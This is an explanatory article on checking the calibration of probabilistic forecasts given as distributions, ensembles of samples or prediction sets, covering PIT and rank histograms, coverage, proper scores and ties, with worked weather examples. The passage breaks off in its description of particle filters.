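# Checking the calibration of predictions given as samples or sets

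## What does it mean for a distribution, a cloud of samples or a set to be calibrated?

A probabilistic prediction gives probabilities for the possible outcomes of an event instead of a single best guess. Such predictions are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. This is nearly the whole definition for yes-or-no events. There are several definitions for quantities such as temperature, and which ones can be used depends on whether the prediction is given as a distribution, samples or a set.

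### One forecast in four forms

A model's predictive distribution consists of the probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes of one case. A forecast in its fullest form gives this distribution as a formula, such as a normal distribution with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 2 °C for tomorrow's noon temperature. The formula gives the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(y), which is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. In this example, F(17) = 0.84. Statistical post-processing produces forecasts of this kind. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020) describes a common method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which fits one probability distribution to a batch of wind speed simulations.

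The same forecast can come as a density, a curve f(y) where the area under it between two temperatures is the probability of that range. When the outcome is a single number, integrating f gives F. But some models supply the density only up to an unknown constant. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that computing this constant is often infeasible for complicated models. A user may then know that the density at 15 °C is 1.65 times the density at 17 °C, but not know the probability that the temperature stays below 17 °C.

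A forecast can also be a list of samples, such as 20 temperatures starting with 12.1, 13.4 and 13.9. A cloud is a finite collection of M samples that represents a predictive distribution. Weather centres call it an ensemble and make it by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ensemble in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) has 51 members. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) groups ensembles with samples from generative neural networks and from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique for sampling from distributions too complicated to handle directly. A cloud has no F to evaluate. The nearest substitute is the share of samples at or below y, which moves in steps of 1/20 when there are 20 samples.

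Finally, the forecast may be only an interval, 11.7 to 18.3 °C, with a stated probability of 90%. An interval is the simplest prediction set, a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. This probability is called the nominal level and written 1 - alpha, so alpha is 0.1 here. In classification, the set is a list of labels. Quantile regression produces intervals by estimating their two ends directly. Conformal prediction builds a set around any model's output and uses the model's errors on held-out data to choose the set's size. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) covers this method.

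The other three forms are easy to compute from the formula. The interval does not determine the formula, because it does not specify whether 15 °C is more likely than 12 °C, or how the remaining 10% is split between colder and warmer temperatures.

### Why one day cannot show calibration

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is 19 °C, outside the forecaster's 90% interval. The forecaster may still be calibrated, since calibrated 90% intervals miss on one day in ten. An outcome of 15 °C, inside the interval, wouldn't prove that the forecaster is calibrated either, because an interval that was far too wide would also contain it. A single outcome can contradict a forecast outright only if the forecast ruled it out, and nobody observes the true probabilities for that day.

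Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialise. They follow a principle of the statistician Philip Dawid: judge a forecaster on the pairs of forecast and outcome alone, whatever method produced the forecasts. (Meteorologists also use "calibration" for the act of repairing a forecast. The property is what matters here.)

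Sharpness is how concentrated a prediction is, so it can be measured before the outcome is known. Gneiting and colleagues distinguish it from calibration with a simulation, restated here for temperatures. Let Y be a day's temperature, measured as a departure from the long-run average in convenient units. Each day has a signal x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y then follows a normal distribution with mean x and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows x and issues that distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores x and always issues the long-run distribution of all days, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

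The ideal forecaster's 90% interval is 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is 4.65 units wide, and each contains the temperature on 90% of days, as it should. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the standard calibration check gave essentially the same result for both. But anyone deciding whether to protect a crop tonight would want the ideal forecaster's prediction, because the climatological forecast is the same in a cold spell as in a heatwave. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should aim for the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated. Sharpness is of little use without calibration, since anyone can issue a narrow interval.

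### Probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration

The most widely used definition for full distributions works with the value F(Y), the predictive CDF at the outcome that occurred. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecast for tomorrow is the normal distribution above and the temperature is 17 °C, the PIT is 0.84. A forecaster with continuous CDFs is probabilistically calibrated if the PIT is uniform on 0 to 1 over all cases:

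P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

When forecast distributions are calibrated, the outcome falls in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution on a tenth of occasions, and likewise for any other fraction. (The next section derives why a correct forecast has this property.) An interval from the forecast's 5% point to its 95% point therefore contains the outcome 90% of the time (Gneiting and Resin, 2021, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*).

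The condition pools all cases, so opposite errors can cancel. Auto-calibration removes this escape. It requires that, among all the cases that received the same forecast F, the outcomes follow F:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration, but the converse is false, as a construction by Gneiting and Resin shows. In terms of temperature, the range has a cool, a mild and a warm band of equal width, with probability spread evenly within each band. The forecaster issues three different forecasts, each on a third of days.

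| Forecast: cool / mild / warm | Actual frequency on those days |
|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 10% / 40% |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 10% / 80% / 10% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 40% / 10% / 50% |

Every row is wrong, yet the PIT is uniform. With the first forecast, the top quarter of the PIT scale, where F(Y) exceeds 0.75, is the warm band, and the outcome falls there 40% of the time. With the second forecast it is again the warm band, at 10%. With the third it is the upper half of the warm band, which gets half of 50%, or 25%. These three percentages average 25%, as a uniform PIT requires, and the other three quarters work out the same way. The average forecast is also right, since each band has probability one third both in the long run and averaged over the forecasts. Gneiting and Resin call this last property marginal calibration, which is different from the marginal coverage defined below.

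For binary outcomes, the two main definitions coincide. For continuous outcomes, auto-calibration is the better definition but is harder to use. Resin and colleagues call it very difficult, if not impossible, to check. A system that issues a slightly different distribution every day never produces a group of cases with the same forecast. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) starts from auto-calibration partly because the definition applies unchanged to forecasts of several quantities at once, and treats the uniform PIT as one consequence of it.

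Auto-calibration still does not require the forecaster to have any information about the day in question. The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated because it gives the same forecast every day. "All cases with that forecast" therefore means all days, and over all days the temperature follows the long-run distribution.

### What a calibrated cloud is

Resin and colleagues show that even a perfect cloud can look miscalibrated if we turn it into a distribution, with probability 1/M on each sample, and apply the definitions above. Suppose 20 samples and the outcome all come independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the 21 values is equally likely to be the smallest, and equally likely to be the largest, so the outcome falls below every sample with probability 1/21 and above every sample with probability 1/21, which together make up about 9.5% of cases. The distribution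 built from the samples gives those regions probability zero, so it is not auto-calibrated, and its PIT is not uniform either.

A definition of calibration for clouds has to compare the outcome with the samples themselves. Random quantities are exchangeable if they have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are balls drawn from an urn without replacement, where each draw changes the odds for the next. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, recommend assuming exchangeability rather than the stronger condition of independence for weather ensembles, because ensemble members are independent only given the state of the forecasting system. Across different days the members move together, since nearly all of them are high on a warm day, but they remain exchangeable.

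A cloud of samples is calibrated if, when the outcome is shuffled in among them, no statistical regularity would help anyone pick it out. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) works from the same idea. One consequence is that two members must covary with each other exactly as much as either covaries with the truth. An ensemble whose members covary more with each other than with the real weather is therefore miscalibrated, even if its long-run mean and variance are correct.

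Conformal prediction also relies on exchangeability, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning the earlier pairs of features and outcomes together with the new pair. For a cloud, the samples and the outcome within a single case must be exchangeable.

### Coverage of prediction sets

A set has no PIT. One can ask only whether it contained the outcome, and how often. Write x for the features of a case (for a patient, perhaps age and symptoms) and C(x) for the set that the method returns. Marginal coverage averages over all cases:

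P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 - alpha.

Conditional coverage makes the same demand for each value of the features:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 - alpha for almost every x.

Angelopoulos and colleagues ask for coverage of "at least" 1 - alpha, while *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the marginal aim as an equality. The inequality only limits how often the set misses the outcome, so an interval from minus to plus infinity satisfies it. The equality is closer to calibration in the ordinary sense.

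Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Marginal coverage allows these ranges to be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. If patients under 25 make up 4% of the clinic, 99% coverage among everyone else is enough to reach 95% overall. Marginal coverage is the average of the conditional coverages, weighted by how common each kind of patient is, so conditional coverage implies marginal coverage but not the reverse.

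The climatological forecaster is a cleaner example, because nothing about its forecast is wrong on average. Its 90% interval runs from -2.33 to 2.33. This interval contains the temperature 98% of the time on days with signal x = 0, but only 63% of the time on unusually warm days with x = 2. So auto-calibration, which groups cases by the forecast they received, does not imply conditional coverage, which groups them by their features. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, group by the forecast because impossibility results limit the guarantees that can hold for every value of the features.

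If a forecaster's F is the true distribution of Y given x, the forecasts are auto-calibrated and therefore probabilistically calibrated. For continuous outcomes, the intervals between their quantiles also have conditional coverage, and therefore marginal coverage. A uniform PIT is a weaker condition, but it still guarantees marginal coverage for every interval between two fixed quantiles. Correct coverage of a single 90% interval does not guarantee correct coverage at other levels, or that outcomes fall above and below the interval equally often.

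### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Calibration and sharpness are separate properties, but someone choosing between two forecasters often wants one number that measures both. A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a forecast P when the outcome is y. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p - y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

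If the event's true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = (p - q)² + q(1 - q),

and the smallest value comes at p = q. The plain distance |p - y| lacks this property. With a true rain probability of 0.3, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.42, and one who always answers "no chance" has 0.30. Proper rules exist for whole distributions too. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the events "Y is at most t" over all thresholds t, and one can estimate it from a cloud.

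Proper scores can distinguish between forecasters who are both calibrated. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.1 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half. A forecaster who always answers 0.3 is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who gives the right probability each day is also calibrated and scores 0.17. A third, who exaggerates and answers 0 and 0.6, is miscalibrated every day but scores 0.18, which is better than the calibrated forecaster who always answers 0.3. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general decomposition, in which an expected proper score equals miscalibration, minus the forecaster's ability to tell cases apart, plus the uncertainty of the outcome. A forecaster can therefore have a good score and poor calibration, so calibration has to be checked separately.

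## Why does the standard calibration test need a cumulative distribution function?

The standard test checks whether the PIT values, F(Y), from many cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test works because a correct continuous forecast has a uniform PIT, whatever the shape of the forecast.

### Why a correct forecast has a uniform PIT

Suppose Y has the continuous CDF F, and pick any u between 0 and 1. F rises from 0 to 1 without jumps, so it equals u somewhere. Let q be the largest number with F(q) = u. Then F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at most q, so

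P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = u.

This is the definition of a uniform distribution. In the temperature example, the PIT is at most 0.84 exactly when the temperature is at most 17 °C, which has probability 0.84.

The result does not depend on the shape of F. A forecaster can issue a narrow normal distribution on Monday and a wide, skewed one on Tuesday. If both are right, both PIT values come from the same uniform distribution and can go into one histogram. The temperatures themselves can't be pooled this way, because each comes from a distribution that may never occur again.

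The proof also assumes that the forecaster fixes F before seeing Y, which Dawid calls "no peeping" in the lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. In the extreme case, a model that centres a symmetric forecast on the outcome has a PIT of 1/2 every time. A milder version of this problem occurs when statisticians check a Bayesian model on the same data they used to fit it. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) shows that this double use of the data pulls PIT values towards 1/2, and that they become uniform only as the amount of data grows without limit.

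### How the proof became a test

Gneiting and colleagues credit the test to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and to *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (1998) by Diebold, Gunther and Tay, who trace the transform back to at least Rosenblatt in 1952. Dawid considers a forecaster who predicts each observation from the ones before it. If the forecasts come from the true joint distribution of the series, the PIT values are independent and uniform. This holds whatever the true distribution is, so an evaluator can run the test without knowing it.

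Different users lose money from different forecasting errors, so no ranking of two wrong forecasts can suit them all. But the true distribution serves every user at least as well, on average, as any other forecast. Diebold and colleagues therefore proposed using the PIT to test whether the forecast is the true distribution. They recommended plotting a histogram of the PIT values and a correlogram, which shows the correlation between values a given number of days apart. They preferred plots because a formal test of uniformity can reject a forecast without indicating what is wrong with it.

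They tried both plots on 8,000 simulated financial returns in which calm and turbulent periods alternate, fitting models on the first half and evaluating forecasts on the second. One forecaster issued the long-run distribution of returns every day, ignoring the fact that turbulent days follow turbulent days. Its PIT histogram was almost flat and did not reveal this error, but the correlogram of the squared deviations of the PIT from its average did.

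### A forecast that is too narrow

Suppose the forecast is always N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the truth is N(0,4), with standard deviation 2. Write Φ for the CDF of N(0,1). The PIT is Φ(Y), and

P(Φ(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ Φ⁻¹(u)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2).

For u = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(u) is -1.28, half of that is -0.64, and Φ(-0.64) is 0.26. So 26% of the outcomes have PIT values below 0.1, instead of 10%.

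| PIT between | Share of outcomes | Share if the forecast were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 26.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 7.6% | 10% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 6.0% | 10% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 5.0% | 10% |

The upper half of the histogram mirrors the lower, so the histogram is U-shaped. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes this shape as the sign of an underdispersed forecast, one whose intervals are too narrow. This forecast's 90% interval contains only 59% of outcomes.

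Diebold and colleagues give a general formula for the height of this curve. At the PIT value of an outcome y, the height is f(y)/p(y), where f is the true density and p is the forecast density. Here the ratio is ½exp(3y²/8). It is one half at the centre, where the forecast puts twice as much probability as it should, and grows without limit in the tails.

If the forecast is N(0,4) and the truth N(0,1), the histogram has a hump in the middle, and the lowest tenth of the PIT range receives 0.5% of outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use the variance of the PIT to measure such errors. A uniform PIT has variance 1/12, or about 0.083, while the narrow forecast gives 0.148 and the wide one 0.032.

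All of this requires the value of F at the outcome. An evaluator may not have that value, or may have it and still not get a uniform PIT, for four common reasons.

### When F has no formula

This is often a minor inconvenience. Even the normal CDF has no elementary formula, so software computes it numerically. When the prediction is for a single number, a computer can integrate the density by adding up the areas of narrow strips under it. This works even if the density is known only up to a constant factor. If g is the density without its constant, the PIT is the area under g to the left of y divided by the total area under g, because the constant cancels.

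With M independent samples, the share at or below y estimates F(y) with a standard error of √(F(y)(1 - F(y))/M). When F(y) is 0.84, the standard error is 0.08 with 20 samples and 0.004 with 10,000. Drawing 10,000 samples is feasible with a fast sampler, but not when each sample requires a run of a global weather model.

The estimate also distorts the histogram. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the scores software, draws 100 samples from a perfect forecast on each of 10,000 days and sorts the estimated PITs into 20 bins. The first bin is slightly too high because the estimate has 101 equally likely values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Six of them fall in the first bin, which runs from 0 to 0.05 inclusive, and five fall in each of the others. The first bin should therefore receive 5.9% of cases and the others 5.0% each. The tutorial suggests that users may prefer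 a rank histogram, which counts where the outcome falls among the samples without turning them into a CDF.

### When F has jumps

A rainfall forecast might give a 60% chance of no rain at all. Its CDF is 0 for negative amounts and jumps to 0.6 at zero. On a dry day F(Y) is exactly 0.6, and it is never lower, so even a correct forecast produces no PIT values below 0.6.

The scores tutorial has an example in which the effect looks like bias. Each day has a signal x drawn from N(0,1), and a perfect forecaster predicts N(x,1). Negative values in both the forecast and the outcome are then replaced by zero. About 19% of the uncorrected PIT values fall above 0.9. On one day in ten, x is below -1.28, so the forecast gives zero a probability above 0.9 and every possible outcome has a PIT above 0.9. On the other nine days in ten, 10% of the PIT values are above 0.9, as they should be, so the total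 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The repair is to spread each jump over the stretch of the PIT scale that it skips. Write F(y-) for the value of F just below y, and let V be a random number, uniform on 0 to 1, that has nothing to do with the forecast or the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan define the randomised PIT as

Z = F(Y-) + V(F(Y) - F(Y-)).

A dry day in the rainfall example gets a random value between 0 and 0.6. If the forecast is right, 60% of days are dry, so their values fill that interval evenly and Z is uniform. Where F has no jump, the formula reduces to F(Y).

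The cumulative distribution function of a count jumps at every possible value. *Bayesian Statistical Inversion for High-Dimensional Computer Model Output and Spatially Distributed Counts* (2025) applies the randomised PIT to particle counts from the IBEX satellite. The histogram for 2009 to 2011 is crater-shaped, with too many observations in the tails of the predictions.

Randomisation has the drawback that two people with the same forecasts and data get different histograms. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without random numbers. Suppose a forecast gives the counts 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the outcome is 1. F jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 there. The randomised PIT puts the whole case into one randomly chosen bin in that range, while the non-random version puts a quarter of the case into each of the four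 bins of width 0.1. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) writes this out as a function for each case i:

- Fᵢ(u) = 0 if u is below F(y-)
- Fᵢ(u) = (u - F(y-)) / (F(y) - F(y-)) if u lies between F(y-) and F(y)
- Fᵢ(u) = 1 if u is above F(y)

The evaluator averages these functions over all cases, and the height of each bin is the rise of the average across it. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that this equals the average over infinitely many repetitions of the randomised version, and that removing the noise gives tests more power to detect a wrong model. The non-random version is also the default in *pit_histogram_sample*, a function in the R package scoringutils. (The randomised formula in that function's documentation contains a misprint: it starts from F(y) instead of F(y-), which can give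 values above 1.)

### When the outcome is a vector

A forecast of temperature and wind speed together also has a CDF. F(a, b) is the probability that the temperature is at most a and the wind speed at most b. But F(Y) is usually not uniform, even if the forecast is perfect.

The simplest case is two independent quantities U and V, each uniform on 0 to 1. Their joint CDF is F(u, v) = uv, so the would-be PIT is the product UV. If V is below t, the product is below t whatever U is. If V equals some v above t, the product is at most t when U is at most t/v. Adding these up,

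P(UV ≤ t) = t + ∫ₜ¹ (t/v) dv = t - t ln t.

At t = 0.5 this is 0.85, whereas a uniform PIT would give 0.5. A third of all values fall in the lowest tenth and about 0.5% in the highest. Anyone who read a histogram of these values as an ordinary PIT histogram would conclude that the forecaster badly overpredicts. The same numbers hold for any two independent continuous quantities, because their separate PITs are independent and uniform.

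The excess arises because F equals 0.5 at many points in the unit square, including (0.5, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0.5). The rectangle below and to the left of each point has area 0.5, but the outcomes with F at most 0.5 fill the union of all these rectangles, which has area 0.85. For a single number, the sets "everything below q" lie inside one another, so only one of them has probability 0.5.

The distribution of F(Y) also depends on how the quantities are related. F(Y) is uniform if V always equals U, but it is always 0 if V always equals 1 - U. Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, cite the result that any distribution on 0 to 1 whose CDF K satisfies K(w) ≥ w can be the distribution of F(Y) under some correct forecast. They restore uniformity by applying to F(Y) its own CDF under the forecast, which is t - t ln t when U and V are independent, and call the result the copula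 PIT.

Diebold and colleagues split the vector into its components. The evaluator computes the PIT of the temperature, then the PIT of the wind speed under the forecast for wind speed given the observed temperature. If the forecast is right, the two values are independent and uniform. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* points out two drawbacks. The order of the variables is arbitrary, and the method essentially needs the joint forecast as a formula because it uses the conditional distributions.

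### When the prediction is one set

A 90% interval from 11.7 to 18.3 °C does not distinguish an outcome of 12 °C from one of 17 °C, because both are hits. If a correct forecast issues the interval between its 5% and 95% points, a hit shows only that the PIT was between 0.05 and 0.95.

If 90% intervals are right given everything the forecaster knew, each outcome falls inside its interval with probability 0.9, independently of earlier cases, so the distribution of hits is known. Diebold and colleagues note that this leaves intervals at other levels unchecked. Suppose the forecast is N(0,1) and the truth is uniform between -1.83 and 1.83. The forecast's 90% interval, from -1.645 to 1.645, contains 90% of outcomes, as it should, but its 50% interval, from -0.67 to 0.67, contains only 37%. A user who receives only the 90% interval cannot detect this error. With a nested family of sets, one for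 each level, the user could recover a position for the outcome by recording the smallest set that contains it.

### What the CDF supplies

To run the test, an evaluator must be able to order the possible outcomes and must know how the actual outcome's position in that order is distributed when the forecast is right. For a single continuous number, the CDF provides both. With samples, the evaluator can still order the outcomes but can only estimate the position. Jumps in the CDF create ties, which the evaluator can break with random numbers. Vectors have no natural order, and although the joint CDF gives them a position, the distribution of that position changes from one forecast to the next. A single set gives only two positions, inside and outside.

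Other orders can also work, but the choice of order determines which errors an evaluator can see. For the forecast N(0,1), one could order outcomes by their distance from 0 and compute 2Φ(|Y|) - 1, which is also uniform if the forecast is right. When the truth is N(0,4), 41% of these values exceed 0.9, compared with 10% under a correct forecast, so this order reveals that the forecast is too narrow. But it cannot distinguish a truth of N(0.5,1) from N(-0.5,1), because the distances have the same distribution.

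### A uniform PIT from forecasts that are all wrong

The ordinary PIT also misses some errors, as the forecaster with the cool, mild and warm bands showed. Gneiting and colleagues give an example with normal distributions, the "unfocused forecaster", from the same simulation as the ideal and climatological forecasters. This forecaster sees the day's signal x but also tosses a coin, which sets τ to 1 or -1. The forecast gives half its weight to the true distribution, N(x,1), and half to N(x + τ,1). Its mean is therefore half a unit from the true mean given x every day, and its variance is 1.25 instead of 1.

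To find the distribution of the PIT, measure temperature from x, so that the truth is N(0,1). On days with τ = 1, the forecast CDF at z is ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z - 1)]. Choose z so that this equals u. The PIT is then at most u when the outcome is at most z, which has probability Φ(z). On days with τ = -1, the forecast is the same curve moved one unit to the left. It reaches u at z - 1, and the outcome is below that point with probability Φ(z - 1). The coin is fair, so over all days

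P(F(Y) ≤ u) = ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z - 1)] = u.

The PIT is exactly uniform over all days, but not for either value of τ. On days with τ = 1, 69% of outcomes fall in the lower half of the forecast and 17.4% in its lowest tenth. On days with τ = -1, the shares are 31% and 2.6%. The alternating bias alone would give a U-shaped histogram and the excess width alone would give a hump-shaped one, but together they cancel. The correlogram doesn't reveal these errors either, because the signals and coin tosses are independent from day to day, so the PIT values are too.

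Other checks do find the fault. Averaged over all days, the forecaster gives about a 10% chance that Y exceeds 2, but this happens on only about 8% of days, so the forecasts are not marginally calibrated. An evaluator could also group the days by forecast. When the forecast is centred at 1, the signal was either 0.5, with τ = 1, or 1.5, with τ = -1. Signals near 0 are more common, so 0.5 is more likely, and 59% of outcomes fall below the centre of the forecast rather than half. When the forecast is centred at -1, 41% of outcomes fall below the centre.

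Gneiting and colleagues also analyse an earlier example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster picks one of three students at random each day. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's half a unit too low, and the third's too wide. The PIT is not exactly uniform this time, but its CDF differs from the uniform one by at most 0.0032. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two curves, would need roughly 180,000 independent cases for a gap of that size to reach its usual 5% threshold.

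## How is a cloud of samples for a single number checked?

A cloud has no CDF, so an evaluator can instead sort the outcome in among the samples and record its rank. If the samples are 12, 14 and 17 °C and the outcome is 15 °C, its rank is 3 out of 4. For a calibrated cloud, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many cases can replace the PIT values in the standard test.

### Why every rank is equally likely

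Suppose that the outcome Y and the M samples are exchangeable, and that no two of these M + 1 values are equal. Pick a rank r. Exactly one of the values has this rank, so their probabilities of having it add up to 1. Exchangeability makes the probabilities equal, since swapping two values leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Therefore

P(rank of Y = r) = 1/(M + 1) for r = 1, 2, ..., M + 1.

With 20 samples, each of the 21 ranks has probability 4.8%. The proof doesn't depend on the distribution the samples come from, so ranks from different days can go in one histogram, as PIT values can.

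The proof doesn't assume that the samples are independent either. Bröcker and Kantz prove the slightly stronger result that someone who sees all 21 values in order, without labels, has only a 1 in 21 chance of picking out the outcome. They also show that the ranks stay uniform within any group of days chosen according to the state of the forecasting system, so an evaluator can check winter and summer separately.

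Even a perfect cloud can look miscalibrated on a group of days chosen by looking at the samples. Suppose a cloud has one sample, drawn from the same distribution as the outcome. If we keep only the days on which the sample is above that distribution's median, the outcome will be below the sample on three days in four. The sample is high on those days partly by chance, and that chance doesn't affect the outcome.

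### Ties

Rainfall forecasts often contain equal values. If 12 of 20 samples are dry and the day is dry too, the outcome could have any rank from 1 to 13. Always giving it rank 1 would fill the left end of the histogram and make a good forecast look too wet. The usual rule is to choose among the tied ranks at random:

rank = 1 + (number of samples below Y) + W,

where W is a random whole number from 0 to N, and N is the number of samples equal to Y. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, define a randomised rank of this kind. (Their printed formula starts W at 1, which would leave the lowest tied rank empty.)

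The rule works because it is equivalent to attaching an independent random number to each of the M + 1 values and using these numbers to settle ties. The values with their random numbers are still exchangeable and never tie, so the proof applies to them. *Rank Histogram*, a tutorial for the scores software, avoids the randomness by splitting each tied case evenly among the possible ranks, so the dry day above adds 1/13 to each of the first 13 ranks.

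### How to read a rank histogram

Allen and colleagues credit the rank histogram to Anderson (1996), Talagrand (1997), and Hamill and Colucci (1997). Anderson's *A method for producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* describes how the sorted ensemble members divide the number line into bins, each equally likely to contain the truth. Anderson applied this to a climate model driven by observed sea surface temperatures and found that its ensembles varied too little in the upper atmosphere. British, European and American weather centres were already using such plots, called Talagrand diagrams, by then.

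The scores tutorial simulates the typical shapes with 10 samples per case and 100,000 cases. The truth has standard deviation 1 around a mean that changes from case to case. If the cloud is calibrated, 9.1% of outcomes should fall in each of the 11 ranks.

| Samples | Lowest rank | Highest rank | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.1% | 9.2% | flat |
| Too narrow (standard deviation 0.77) | 14.0% | 14.0% | U |
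| Too wide (standard deviation 1.3) | 5.3% | 5.3% | dome |
| Too high by 0.3 | 14.1% | 5.5% | slopes down to the right |
| Too low by 0.3 | 5.5% | 14.3% | slopes up to the right |

A U shape or a dome shape means the same as in a PIT histogram. When the samples are too high, the outcome tends to be among the smallest values, so the left side of the histogram is taller.

Hamill warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U can also come from conditional bias, an error whose direction depends on the situation. Suppose the spread is right, but the samples are one standard deviation too high on half of all days and one too low on the other half. With a very large cloud, about 20% of outcomes then fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks and another 20% in the highest tenth. Widening this ensemble would flatten the histogram without removing the error.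 Separate histograms for the two kinds of day would reveal the error, because they would slope in opposite directions.

Opposite errors can cancel in a rank histogram, as they can in a PIT histogram. The scores tutorial adapts Hamill's example of the three students, with forecasts that are too low in a city, too high on a hill and too wide in a valley. Together, these forecasts give an almost flat histogram, but counting the city cases ten times makes it slope upwards. A flat histogram also doesn't mean that the forecasts are accurate. In the first simulation, all four miscalibrated clouds had a better continuous ranked probability score than a climatological cloud with a flat histogram.

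### Why a perfect small cloud looks overconfident

Users often turn a cloud into an interval by leaving out the most extreme samples. The uniform ranks give the coverage of such an interval exactly. Write X₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest sample. The outcome lies between X₍ᵢ₎ and X₍ⱼ₎ when at least i and at most j - 1 samples are below it, so its rank is between i + 1 and j. There are j - i such ranks, each with probability 1/(M + 1), so

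P(X₍ᵢ₎ < Y < X₍ⱼ₎) = (j - i)/(M + 1).

With M = 20, the interval from the 2nd to the 19th sample holds 18 of the 20 samples, or 90%. But even if the cloud is perfect, the interval covers the outcome with probability only 17/21, or 81%, so an evaluator who expected 90% would wrongly call the cloud overconfident.

The shortfall arises because 18 samples have only 17 gaps between them, while the outcome can fall into any of 21 places, including the two beyond the most extreme samples. It shrinks as the cloud grows:

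| Samples | Interval holding 90% of them | Coverage if the cloud is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2nd to 19th | 81.0% |
| 40 | 3rd to 38th | 85.4% |
| 100 | 6th to 95th | 88.1% |
| 1,000 | 51st to 950th | 89.8% |

The simplest correction is to compare the observed coverage of the interval from the i-th to the j-th of M sorted samples with (j - i)/(M + 1) instead of the share of samples inside. With 20 samples, the interval from the 2nd to the 19th should contain about 81% of outcomes, and coverage of 90% is a reason to suspect the cloud.

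To get a real 90% interval, the user instead has to choose i and j so that j - i is at least 0.9(M + 1). With 20 samples, j - i must be at least 18.9, so only the full range from the smallest to the largest sample is wide enough. It covers 19/21, or 90.5%. The full range of M samples covers (M - 1)/(M + 1), which reaches 1 - alpha only if M is at least 2/alpha - 1. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 19 samples, a 95% interval 39 and a 99% interval 199. With fewer samples, the user has to extend the interval beyond the observed range, for example by fitting a normal distribution, and the coverage then depends on whether that distribution has the right shape.

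These probabilities are averages over both clouds and outcomes. If the 20 samples are independent, the true probability that the outcome falls between the 2nd and 19th smallest samples varies from cloud to cloud, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

### What a particle filter does

Particle filters also produce clouds, but with complications that affect the ranking. They track something that nobody observes directly, such as the position and speed of a ship seen only on a noisy radar. The hidden quantities are the state. A particle is one guess at the state, and the cloud of particles represents the probabilities of the possible states. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, starts with M particles drawn from an initial distribution and repeats three steps:

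1. Move each particle forward with the model of how the state changes, including the model's random disturbances. The moved particles predict the next state.
2. When the new observation y arrives, give each particle a weight proportional to p(y | x), the probability density of that observation if the particle's state x were the true one. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Resample: draw M particles with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. Particles that fit the observation badly tend to disappear, and good ones are copied.

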